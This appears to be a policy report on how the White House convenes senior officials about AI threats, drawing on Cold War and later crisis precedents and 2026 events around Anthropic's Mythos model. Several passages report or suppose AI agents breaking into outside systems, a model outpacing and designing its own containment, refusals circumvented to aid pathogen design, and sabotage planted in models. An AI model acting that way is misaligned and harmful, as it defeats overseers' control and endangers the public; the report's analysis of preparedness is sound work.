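The plan lasted about a month. The Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog aboard on 3 November, and days later the Pentagon told the Army to prepare its own launch. Hagen's test rocket exploded on its pad on 6 December, in front of the press. The Army put up the first American satellite on 31 January 1958, and Congress created NASA that summer. Eisenhower had badly misjudged how long the public would put up with coming second, but he judged the military danger more accurately than his critics, who spent the next three years warning of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

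Quarles said at the meeting that the Soviets had helped to establish that satellites may cross borders freely, because Sputnik had flown over nearly every country and none had protested. The remark was farsighted, as the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960.

The Soviets announced Sputnik within hours, and the satellite itself was harmless. The worry was about the rocket that launched it, which could also carry a warhead. A likely AI shock, such as a foreign laboratory releasing a very capable model for anyone to download, would be just as public, but criminals could use the model the same week. Eisenhower could also raise Sputnik at a weekly council meeting, whereas the council now meets rarely.

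### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, water pumps stopped at a nuclear reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators misread their instruments and concluded that the reactor held too much water. They cut back the emergency cooling, and the core began to melt.

Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The commission's report that October described a warning that could have prevented it. Operators at a similar plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake in 1977. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned colleagues in early 1978 that the mistake could happen again with worse results. The company never passed the warning on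 to the operators at Three Mile Island.

News of the accident also traveled slowly. The plant telephoned the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, but reached an answering service because the office had not yet opened. The regulator told the White House at about 9.15, some five hours after the pumps stopped.

Carter's aides followed events from a distance until Friday morning, when a helicopter measured a high level of radiation directly above the plant. Staff at the regulator's headquarters had just calculated that a serious leak would produce the same level on the ground. They took the helicopter's reading as confirmation of a leak and recommended an evacuation. Governor Dick Thornburgh eventually advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 144,000 people left the area.

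Senior officials met in the Situation Room that afternoon, about two and a half days after the accident began. They mostly prepared to evacuate more people in case it became necessary, while trying to get better information. Jack Watson, Carter's assistant for relations with state governments, coordinated the agencies. According to one of Thornburgh's aides, the White House asked the governor not to request a formal emergency declaration because it feared causing panic, and promised federal help without one.

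Carter made his most useful decision in a telephone call rather than in the meeting. He asked the head of the regulator to send someone to the site who could speak for the government, and Harold Denton, a senior engineer at the regulator, arrived on Friday afternoon. White House technicians gave him direct telephone lines because callers had jammed the ordinary ones. Denton briefed Carter, the governor and the press, and the contradictory statements largely stopped.

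The regulator's experts still disagreed over the weekend. Some feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor was collecting oxygen and might explode, while others on the site thought this was chemically impossible under those conditions. Carter toured the plant on Sunday 1 April while they were still arguing. That afternoon, those who had feared an explosion accepted that they had miscalculated.

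Officials had therefore spent a weekend on a danger that did not exist, and they had also underestimated the damage already done. Years later, engineers lowered a camera into the reactor and found that around half the core had melted. But the containment building had held, and the Kemeny Commission judged that the main effect on people's health was mental stress.

Three Mile Island is in one respect the best precedent for an AI accident, because a private company ran the reactor and understood it better than the government did. But the company had one damaged plant in one place, which Harold Denton of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could visit in person. The commission had licensed the plant, and physicists knew the laws that governed it, even if some of them made mistakes under pressure. A misbehaving AI model may be running on thousands of computers, and its developers may be unable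 to explain its behavior. AI also has no equivalent of the commission that could provide an expert like Denton.

### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 intruders began breaking into unclassified American military computers through a known flaw in a common operating system. They got into at least 11 Defense Department systems, according to FBI records collected by the National Security Archive (2023). Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise.

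The intrusions came after Iraq had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from several sites and while the United States was sending 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. Some passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. FBI headquarters told its field offices that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised "major concerns" at the Pentagon.

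On 25 February, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told reporters that the attack was the most organized and systematic the Pentagon had yet seen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says Its Computers Hit by Hackers* (1998). DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* reports that he later said officials became fairly sure after about a week that the attackers were ordinary hackers, but could not be certain because of the foreign connection. The culprits were two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, and Ehud Tenenbaum, a slightly older teenager in Israel who had been coaching them.

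The National Security Archive's account mentions no meeting of the principals or deputies. The Pentagon, the FBI and the Air Force's investigators did the work. They could fix the flaw, watch the intruders or trace them. Tracing was slow because the teenagers had passed through computers at universities and private companies, and the FBI needed consent or a court order to examine those computers. Harvard gave agents its system records on 13 February. Another computer owner volunteered to help, and an Air Force agent asked the owner only to stop the machine from deleting its old logs.

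Solar Sunrise had more effect on the White House afterward. The previous year, a Pentagon exercise called Eligible Receiver had exposed weak detection, unsettled legal questions and confusion about who was in charge. A later briefing to the Joint Chiefs concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed these problems. In May 1998 Bill Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure. It gave presidential backing to an FBI-run center that brought together investigators from several agencies, which the FBI had set up during the intrusions. The center's first director, Michael Vatis, who is not a neutral judge, credits it with the quick result.

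The episode mattered, though the intruders' youth and the Pentagon's alarm make it look comic. The teenagers had reached systems that the military needed to pay its people and move its supplies. An enemy who altered the data during a deployment could have caused real trouble. Tenet cited these systems to the Senate as evidence of a serious threat (*Unclassified Testimony for George J. Tenet*, 1998).

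An intrusion by an AI agent could easily start with the same confusion, and Solar Sunrise is a good reason not to name a foreign government in the first week. It is less helpful as a guide to stopping the intrusions, because the FBI could end them by finding three teenagers. If an AI agent had strayed from a company's test, the FBI might have nobody to arrest, and the intrusions would continue until someone found and shut down every copy of the agent. Investigators also had three weeks in Solar Sunrise because the teenagers worked at human speed.

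### Russian interference in the 2016 election

An FBI agent first called the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 to warn that Russian hackers had got into its network. The committee's technical staff did not take the call very seriously. The committee hired the security company CrowdStrike the following spring, and in June 2016 CrowdStrike publicly blamed two groups linked to Russian intelligence. On 22 July the website WikiLeaks published thousands of the party's stolen emails.

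The Senate Intelligence Committee reconstructed the White House's response in a heavily redacted bipartisan report in 2020. In early August 2016, CIA director John Brennan brought Obama highly sensitive intelligence on Russia's election interference and Vladimir Putin's part in it. A few principals then began meeting in the Situation Room. According to press accounts, they followed much the same secrecy rules as before the bin Laden raid. More cabinet members joined over the following weeks.

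Officials considered public blame, economic sanctions, a cyber operation against Russia and private warnings. They hesitated because Obama might appear to be helping Hillary Clinton, and Donald Trump was already saying that the election would be rigged. A loud warning could also make voters doubt the result, as Russia wanted. And if the United States retaliated, Russia might attack voting systems on election day.

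The principals decided to warn Russia first and punish it later. Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China on 5 September. The Department of Homeland Security offered to help states protect their voting systems, but some state officials resented the offer as federal interference. On 7 October the department and the Director of National Intelligence publicly blamed Russia. The statement got little attention because, within about an hour, news organizations reported on a recording of Trump boasting about groping women and WikiLeaks began releasing another set of stolen emails. Obama imposed sanctions and expelled 35 Russian officials on 29 December, after the election.

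The government correctly blamed Russia early on, and later investigations named individual Russian officers. It was slower to see how much Russia was also doing through fake American accounts on social media. The Senate committee found no evidence that anyone had changed votes. It found that Russia continued its interference after Obama's warnings, but could not tell whether the warnings had kept Putin from doing worse.

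The committee called the decision to limit and delay the flow of information understandable, but concluded that it had hampered the government's response. For example, the staff of Michael Daniel, the White House Cybersecurity Coordinator, had been preparing ways to hit back at Russia in cyberspace, but had to stop that August. Daniel told the committee in 2018 that his superiors thought too many people were involved in preparing options, and that other work on the response continued.

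Obama was cautious because he was choosing how to act during an election that one side would accuse him of rigging, a constraint that might well be absent in an AI emergency. He was also dealing with Putin, who could understand a threat and weigh it against what he hoped to gain. A President could threaten a government that had stolen a model, but it would be pointless to threaten a model that was acting on its own.

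### What the cases have in common

| Case | From first sign to senior meeting | Forum | Main decision | Early mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, 1949 | 110 days to the special committee's first meeting | NSC committee of three | Pursue the hydrogen bomb | Expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 |
| Sputnik, 1957 | 6 days | Full council, at a regular meeting | Keep the existing satellite program | Trusted that program to satisfy the public |
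| Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 2½ days | Agencies in the Situation Room | Send Denton and prepare for a larger evacuation | Feared an impossible explosion |
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | No known committee meeting | Pentagon and FBI | Trace the intruders | Suspected Iraq |
| Election interference, 2016 | 11 months from the FBI's first call, or a few weeks from the July leak | Restricted meetings of principals | Warn Russia, and punish it after the election | Paid too little attention to social media |

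Five cases are too few to support firm rules, and all five are famous. The Air Force's 111 false alarms never became White House crises, and a danger that officials dealt with quietly would leave less of a record. The country also survived all five without great loss of life, so these cases can't show how the system would cope with a disaster.

Officals got something important wrong at the start every time. They blamed the wrong culprit only in Solar Sunrise, where a military crisis gave them a suspect before they had evidence. (The fear of a foreign attack during the outages of November 2026 was similar.) In the other cases they were mistaken about timing or about the state of a machine. An early briefing on an AI threat would probably be most reliable on what had visibly happened and least reliable on how bad it would get.

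In every case senior officials relied on technical specialists to establish the facts, some of them outside the government. Tracerlab analyzed the Soviet debris, and CrowdStrike identified the Russian hackers. Presidents were much less willing to take scientists' advice on policy. Truman accepted what the atomic scientists told him about the hydrogen bomb's power but overruled most of them on whether to develop it. Eisenhower did follow Bronk's advice on Sputnik, but it matched what he had already told the press. This division of labor is sensible as long as the experts can correct the facts after politicians have started to act on them, as they did on the Sunday at Three Mile Island.

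Secrecy did the most damage when it shut out people inside the government. It kept Daniel's cyber staff from working on options, and it probably contributed to the CIA's outdated estimate in 1949. Kennan's absence had more to do with his opinions than with secrecy. Eisenhower, by contrast, let more than 30 people into the Sputnik meeting, and the only real argument against his plan came from one of them, the man in charge of propaganda. But Eisenhower had few secrets to protect that day. In 2016 a leak could have exposed the CIA's sources, so it would have been reckless for the principals to invite 30 people.

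How quickly officials acted depended more often on publicity than on the danger. The atomic energy commissioners wanted an early decision from Truman mainly because Congress was about to take up the hydrogen bomb and they expected leaks. Vice President Nixon warned at the Sputnik meeting that Congress would demand to know how much each country had spent on missiles. In 2016 the restricted meetings began after WikiLeaks had published the emails, although the FBI had known about the intrusion for most of a year. Developers and officials can keep a dangerous AI model secret for longer than the Soviets kept Sputnik secret, which removes the pressure that most reliably led senior officials to meet.

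## How the White House has convened on AI threats

Trump administration officials held many meetings about dangerous AI models in 2026. Press reports and official statements about these meetings seldom specify which body met, and none names the Principals Committee or the Deputies Committee. Cabinet secretaries summoned executives, the Chief of Staff brought departments together, and in October Trump created a task force. His predecessor had relied on a standing group, which Trump abolished in June.

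### The coordination group of 2024

Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security, in October 2024. It created a coordination group of chief AI officers from the main security departments and intelligence agencies. The group was meant to align how agencies bought, tested and used AI, so it was closer to a Policy Coordination Committee than to a crisis team.

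In NSM-25, Biden also told the AI Safety Institute, as the Commerce Department's testing center was then called, to report to the President on its tests of frontier models at least once a year, through the National Security Advisor. A yearly report is too slow to warn of an emergency, but it gave the testers a regular link to the official who chairs the Principals Committee.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance when he signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In the published text, Trump did not replace the coordination group or mention either senior committee. He gave individual departments tasks, most due within 90 or 120 days, and asked for several results to go to the science adviser, the National Cyber Director or the National Security Advisor.

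Trump defined "AI incident response" in NSPM-11, but the term appears nowhere else in the published text. He may have used it in a classified annex that was due by early September. The definition covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack. It is a poorer fit for an agent that breaks into someone else's network, because that agent may not be malfunctioning. In NSPM-11, Trump also told officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government by early October. These experts could help in an emergency session if they already had security clearances.

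### Ten days in April

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led to the best-documented series of meetings. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organizations. An unnamed company official said in a Miami Herald article that, before this limited release, Anthropic briefed senior officials across the government on how Mythos could help both attackers and defenders. It also spoke to staff at CISA and Commerce's testing center. If that account is right, Anthropic warned the government before the public heard about the model, a much better outcome than Australia had with OpenAI's agent.

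On Tuesday 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of big banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

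Bessent and Powell did not need an NSC committee to warn the banks, because both already dealt with them and were passing on a warning rather than choosing between policies. Powell also ran an independent central bank and had no seat on the council. Many of the executives happened to be in Washington for an industry meeting. Officials who wanted to warn the heads of hospitals or water companies in person could not count on their being in town.

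Ten days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, then Chief of Staff. An unnamed official had told the Associated Press about the plan in advance (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). The visit was awkward because the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after Amodei refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but the order was on hold during the case.

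The White House and Anthropic both confirmed the meeting on the record and called it productive. The White House also described it as "introductory" and "constructive". Unnamed sources in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* said that Bessent joined the meeting and that both sides had tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from the company's dealings with other departments. A Trump adviser said that people were complaining and the matter had been "elevated to Susie", who was to hear Amodei out and start to plan a way forward.

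A disagreement between the Pentagon and most of the other departments is a natural subject for the Principals Committee. But a formal session would normally have included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who openly disliked Anthropic. He could have sent the question to the full council by objecting. Axios names nobody from the Pentagon at Wiles's meeting. Leaving the Pentagon out probably made it easier to talk. The Pentagon's absence also suited Anthropic. One official complained to Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

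### Who was in charge in May and June

Around the start of May, the White House began planning an executive order on testing new models and briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early ideas. Sources at AI companies told Axios that the effort included "the West Wing and the National Security Council" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Accounts of the response to Mythos rarely mention the NSC by name. The sources did not mention a committee and may have meant only NSC staff.

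The planning went badly at first. Kevin Hassett, the head of the White House's National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning the approval that new medicines need. Wiles and David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, quickly played this down, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). About a week later, objections from opponents of AI "doomers" (people who expect a catastrophe) delayed the order. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also questioned why the Treasury was involved and what it knew about the subject.

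Trump approved a revised version on the night of Monday 1 June, after what two unnamed officials described as a high-level White House meeting, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Aides drafted the final wording the next morning, and he signed Executive Order 14409 that day, eight weeks after the meeting with the banks. The main change cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30. Even a well-run committee might not have settled that question sooner, since the officials disagreed about whether the government should review models at all.

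In the second week of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic after Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, but Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. The confrontation led to the takedown of two models, Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

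This was one of the government's most forceful actions against an AI developer all year, and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were the two most visible in it. The principals may have discussed the matter first, but Lutnick could impose the controls without them.

The same article describes a growing quarrel between Bessent and Sean Cairncross, then National Cyber Director. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. Cairncross and Chris Fall, of Commerce's testing center, were each holding technical meetings in Washington. The Deputies Committee exists partly to prevent this sort of overlap, but by mid-June there was no visible sign that it had tried to.

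### The meetings of the summer

Senior officials then met "almost daily in recent months" to discuss possible guardrails for AI, according to the summary of a Wall Street Journal story from 17 September, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Sandy Berger gathered the principals about as often during the millennium threat of 1999, but they were trying to stop particular attacks, while the officials of 2026 were mostly making policy. The frequent meetings in 2026 may not have produced many decisions. On 1 and 2 September, at a G20 technology summit in North Carolina, the Commerce Department and the White House's technology office were still at odds, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

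On 4 August, White House officials went over their framework for evaluating frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), published that day. The meeting looks at first like an emergency response, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier and other AI models had got into outside systems.

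The officials probably met when they did because the June order's deadline for the classified tests fell on 1 August. They would probably have held much the same meeting even if no agent had broken into anything.

*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress attacked the administration's approach that week as "ad-hoc". A second version of the article, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026), noted that the new process could affect how companies develop AI even though many of its details were confidential. Keeping the tests secret is defensible because developers could train models to do well on questions they had seen, but it is harder to defend withholding the list of officials who would be told about a bad result.

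### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a more permanent body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on Sunday 4 October. He wrote on social media that it would coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and would "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported the plan a day earlier. According to its account, relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the group would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

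Four officials lead the task force:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who is building the incident reporting system, is a vice chair.
- Scott Kupor came from Silicon Valley and runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.
- Andrew Ferguson has chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

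None of the four can call a meeting of the principals or deputies unless a convener delegates the job. As a nonvoting attendee, Clayton cannot propose an item for the principals' agenda. Kupor and Ferguson hold posts with no regular seat on either committee, and Michael ranks below the deputy secretary who represents the Pentagon among the deputies. If the task force found something alarming, it would depend on Clayton phoning Rubio, who would find a call from the head of the intelligence agencies hard to ignore.

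The task force held its first official meeting on Thursday 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported from an announcement that the White House shared. The members asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, to assess the risks of AI in three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
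- biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both civilian and military uses)
- "model control and accountability"

This is a sensible list. The second area falls almost entirely outside PPD-41, and the third seems to include models that act against their developers' wishes, which PPD-41 covers only in part. The list omits a sudden foreign breakthrough in AI, although Clayton's own agencies would be the first to look for one. Who writes the report may also affect it. Sacks joined the panel of advisers earlier in the year, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) placed him and Michael among those most wary of new regulation. Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight.

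The task force has so far spoken most strongly about incidents. Around the time of the first meeting, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reported. They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account. On television the next day, Clayton called the meeting "very good" and said it built on an accord that AI executives had signed with Trump in September, which Trump calls "morally binding". A company that ignored the warning would therefore risk Trump's anger, and perhaps its federal contracts, but it is not clear that it would be breaking any law.

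Kupor and other officials think that companies can do much of the policing themselves. According to Curi, they argue that outside audits and direct reports to corporate boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to government oversight. Those consequences might well make executives more careful. But an auditor who found a dangerous flaw would report it to the company's directors, who cannot convene the NSC's Deputies Committee.

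The public has learned little about the task force's work since October. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the September accord, but Cairncross left the government in November. The group may be making good progress in private, and its report is not due until mid-February. But in early December, outsiders could not tell whether the early warning system existed in any form.

### Did the principals or deputies meet?

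The table lists the main gatherings of 2026 and the kind of evidence for each. The first entry is a meeting on using AI to defend federal networks, held before the Mythos alarm. NSC officials were among those leading the discussion, according to *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Date | Gathering | Known participants | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Meeting on AI for cyber defense | Federal technology officials, the NSC, the National Cyber Director's office, and the Homeland Security, Justice and State departments | Official readout |
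| Before 7 April | Anthropic's briefings on Mythos | CISA, Commerce's testers and senior officials | One unnamed company official |
| 7 April | Warning to banks | Bessent, Powell and bank chiefs | Unnamed people familiar with the talks |
| 17 April | Meeting with Anthropic | Wiles, Amodei and Bessent | Public statements by both sides, with unnamed sources for Bessent |
| 1 June | "High-level" meeting on the executive order | Not reported | Two unnamed officials |
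| Summer | Near-daily meetings on guardrails | "Senior administration officials" | Wall Street Journal report |
| 4 August | Review of the testing framework | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others | Press report on the same day |
| 15 October | First meeting of the Super Intelligence Force | The task force | White House announcement |

The two meetings most likely to have been formal NSC sessions are the ones with the least information about who attended. Reporters often don't know a meeting's formal name, and their sources may not care about it. If cabinet members met on 1 June to advise Trump on a security order, that "high-level" meeting may have been a meeting of the principals or the full council. Some of the near-daily gatherings could have been deputies' meetings.

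Either committee may have met without any public report. The public learned about the principals' day at Camp David only because three officials talked to Axios, and a classified session on a foreign model would lead to fewer leaks than an argument over regulation. Still, sources describe Wiles, Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross as running the response, and they hardly mention Rubio, who chairs the principals. The most likely explanation is that the White House handled Mythos and the later incidents mainly as questions of technology policy and relations with companies, outside the NSC's committees.

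### Is the approach too ad hoc?

A good deal of evidence supports the lawmakers' complaint. Axios reported in June that the administration's AI team was taking shape "on the fly". Amazon took a safety concern to the Treasury, apparently because Bessent was the official companies trusted. Another example is the informal line from Commerce's testers to the White House, which PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) also reported. An engineer with an urgent warning would have to know which official was currently in favor.

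Kupor offered the administration's best public defense when he told Curi that the worst course would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build regulations on it that had unintended effects. Because AI has changed so quickly, this is a serious argument against detailed rules for models, but a much weaker one against fixed rules for meetings. Officials can decide in advance who will attend an emergency session without knowing anything about the model that causes it.

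A better case for meetings led by the Chief of Staff, which officials have seldom made in public, is that she can summon any department, including Commerce, and has no department of her own to defend. She can also speak to Trump immediately. After a company announced Mythos, Bessent warned the banks on the first day, and Wiles met the company's head ten days after the announcement, even though the company was in court against the government. Under the formal system, officials might have spent those ten days deciding whether the National Security Advisor or the Homeland Security Advisor was responsible for Mythos.

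But the informal approach was less effective at settling disagreements than at getting officials to talk. Bessent and Cairncross were still fighting over their roles two months after Mythos, and Commerce was at odds with the technology office in September. Informal meetings also do not require a written record of decisions, so two departments could leave with different ideas of the plan. Officials can correct such a misunderstanding the next day in a slow debate about guardrails, but they might not have time if a stolen model were already attacking power companies.

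Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, takes a middle position in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He accepts that the industry can regulate itself effectively, but thinks that safety, security and public trust also require the government to work with it and lead in identifying new threats. The task force could do that under its present leaders, but it would still need an established way to get urgent findings to the principals.

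A system built around one person is also vulnerable to that person leaving. Axios wrote in June that Wiles was not usually involved in AI policy from day to day, but The Information later called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler", so her role may have grown over the summer. On 6 November, six days before the national outages began, Trump announced that she was moving to a different job (Phillips, 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*).

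*Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as Chief of Staff. Miller became Homeland Security Advisor at the start of Trump's second term. If he still holds that post, the Chief of Staff can now convene the principals on a homeland threat, which Wiles could not do.

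## When an AI threat would justify an emergency session

The four officials who can call an emergency session have no published rule for when an AI threat justifies one. Trump's NSPM-1 sets no threshold for any kind of danger, and the federal severity scale covers only cyber incidents. A rule may exist in the classified annex to NSPM-11 or in the charter that the Super Intelligence Force adopted in October.

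The nearest thing in public is the definition of "AI incident response" in NSPM-11. In the White House text, the term means preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems". (Spillage usually means that secret information has ended up on a system that shouldn't hold it.)

The definition of an incident covers damage to an AI system but not damage caused by one. A model that works perfectly while helping a terrorist grow a virus would not qualify, because it has not degraded or lost any data. The theft of a model's weights fits awkwardly because the owner still has the original file, though a lawyer might call the theft spillage. A foreign AI breakthrough does not fit. Trump also did not say how to rate an incident's seriousness or whom to notify. He separately defined "controllability"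 as the ability to monitor and correct a system, but did not connect it with incidents.

The narrow definition makes some sense in a directive about adopting AI, since an agency needs a plan for when its own tools fail. But it would not help a National Security Advisor decide whether an alarming report justifies an emergency session.

### Five proposed triggers

Others have proposed broader lists. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used scenarios to test whether the government could detect and respond to an AI emergency. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) sketched categories of incident for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the Commerce Department's testing center. A day later, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published a set of proposals, *America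 Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahmood, 2026).

Wasil and his colleagues, who worry about AI escaping human control, name much the same dangers as Mahmood, who rejects "doomerism". Together, these documents suggest five triggers for an emergency session: a foreign state steals model weights, a system acts outside its developer's control, an AI system attacks infrastructure, a model helps someone make a biological weapon, or AI capabilities suddenly jump at home or abroad.

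**Theft of weights.** In one of the 2024 scenarios, an American company pauses work on a powerful model because it lacks adequate safeguards. Intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign governments know about the model and may try to steal it. One of them succeeds, probably with an insider's help. Wasil and colleagues think the government would then have few options, since nobody can make a thief give back every copy, so they focus mostly on prevention. A sensible trigger for an emergency session would be good evidence that a theft is coming or under way, rather than proof that it has happened. Mahmood adds the threat of sabotage, in which an adversary secretly plants malicious behavior in an American model.

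**Loss of control.** In the first of the 2024 scenarios, a company uses a new model to automate its own AI research. The previous model had made that research two or three times faster, and early estimates suggest that the new one makes it ten times faster. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but executives refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Within a few days to a few months, the model is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of the security meant to contain it.

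Wasil and his colleagues want the government, within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs, to halt the model's development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. It is hard to decide when the 48 hours begin, because a tenfold speedup in research causes no visible damage on the day it happens. A measured speedup could serve as a trigger, but the company would have to measure it honestly and report it.

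**Attack on infrastructure.** Of the five triggers, this one least needs a special AI rule, because PPD-41 already covers such attacks and officials may not know for days that the attackers used a model. But it may be the most likely of the five. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. Ninety percent of respondents rated AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws a critical or high cyber risk.

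**Biological weapons.** In the third 2024 scenario, a company publishes a model's weights after safety tests seem to show that it will refuse dangerous requests. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way around the refusals, and people with little training can use the model to help design a pathogen. Officials could meet when the company publishes the weights, when somebody discovers the workaround, or when people fall ill. Meeting when the workaround is discovered is best, because officials would have real evidence and perhaps some time to act.

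**A jump in capability.** Mahmood wants tools to "track, assess, and potentially disable" dangerous foreign AI projects. He admits nobody knows whether AI will take one year or ten to greatly speed up weapons research. Wasil and his colleagues imagine a model that does five to ten years of military research in one year. They also raise the possibility that a company's leaders could use such a model to seize power. A jump in capability harms no one at first, and the government learns of it only if a company, a tester or a spy reports it.

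Raunak and Cihon instead divide incidents into attacks on an AI system, such as theft or tampering with its training data, and harm that an AI system causes through misuse or malfunction. The second category includes help with a bioweapon, which Trump's definition leaves out. It also includes chatbots that flatter troubled users, so the categories are better for choosing a response plan than for deciding how senior the attendees should be. Their working definition also requires that an AI system has already caused harm, so a test showing that a new model could design a pathogen would not count.

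### Where a warning would stall

None of these proposals includes a threshold. Wasil and colleagues call for "red-lines" or "triggers" that would activate an emergency plan, but leave the government to write them.

They are more specific about how a warning could fail to prompt action. A junior official who hears about a dangerous model may not know whom to tell. A senior official who hears about it may not see the problem, particularly if the danger is that the model has become good at AI research, which sounds harmless. They recommend regular interviews with employees of AI companies, a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency, practice drills, and an office that would alert the President's national security advisers. Their paper predates Trump's second term and relies partly on Biden's reporting rules, which Trump has since revoked, so the gap in detection is probably wider now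 than they described.

Asked what was missing from the country's defenses against AI threats, 59 percent of the practitioners in the 2026 survey chose speed of response, 48 percent chose legal frameworks, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents were clear that no institution had a mechanism for acting on a sign that humans were losing control of an AI system.

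Respondents disagreed widely about how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. These numbers are weak evidence about AI itself, because the respondents were not a random sample and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. But most of the respondents know from experience how the government handles a warning, so their complaint about speed deserves more weight. They answered between 30 April and 15 July, before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

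### What a meeting is worth

Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, *D* the loss that officials would avoid by deciding now, and *C* the cost of meeting. An emergency session pays when

*p* × *D* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / *D*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a session costs $2 million, mostly because a dozen senior officials drop other work, and that a prompt decision about a real threat would save $500 million. By this rule the principals should meet about any warning with more than a 2 in 500, or 0.4 percent, chance of being true.

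That threshold is far too low. Of the 112 alerts from the Air Force's detection system up to September 1949, one was caused by a Soviet bomb. That rate, 0.9 percent, is more than twice the threshold, so Truman's cabinet would also have had to meet about all 111 false alarms. If 250 warnings a year just met the threshold, the principals would hold an emergency session every working day and deal with about one real threat a year.

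*C* and *D* vary from one meeting to the next. The calculation wrongly treats them as fixed, though its arithmetic is correct, since 250 meetings at $2 million each cost exactly the $500 million they save. *C* is much higher for the 200th session of the year than for the first, because by then the secretaries are neglecting other crises and assuming that the latest warning is another false alarm. *D* includes only the damage that the particular meeting prevents. If one department can handle the threat alone, or if the deputies could decide just as well tomorrow, *D* is close to zero however severe the threat is.

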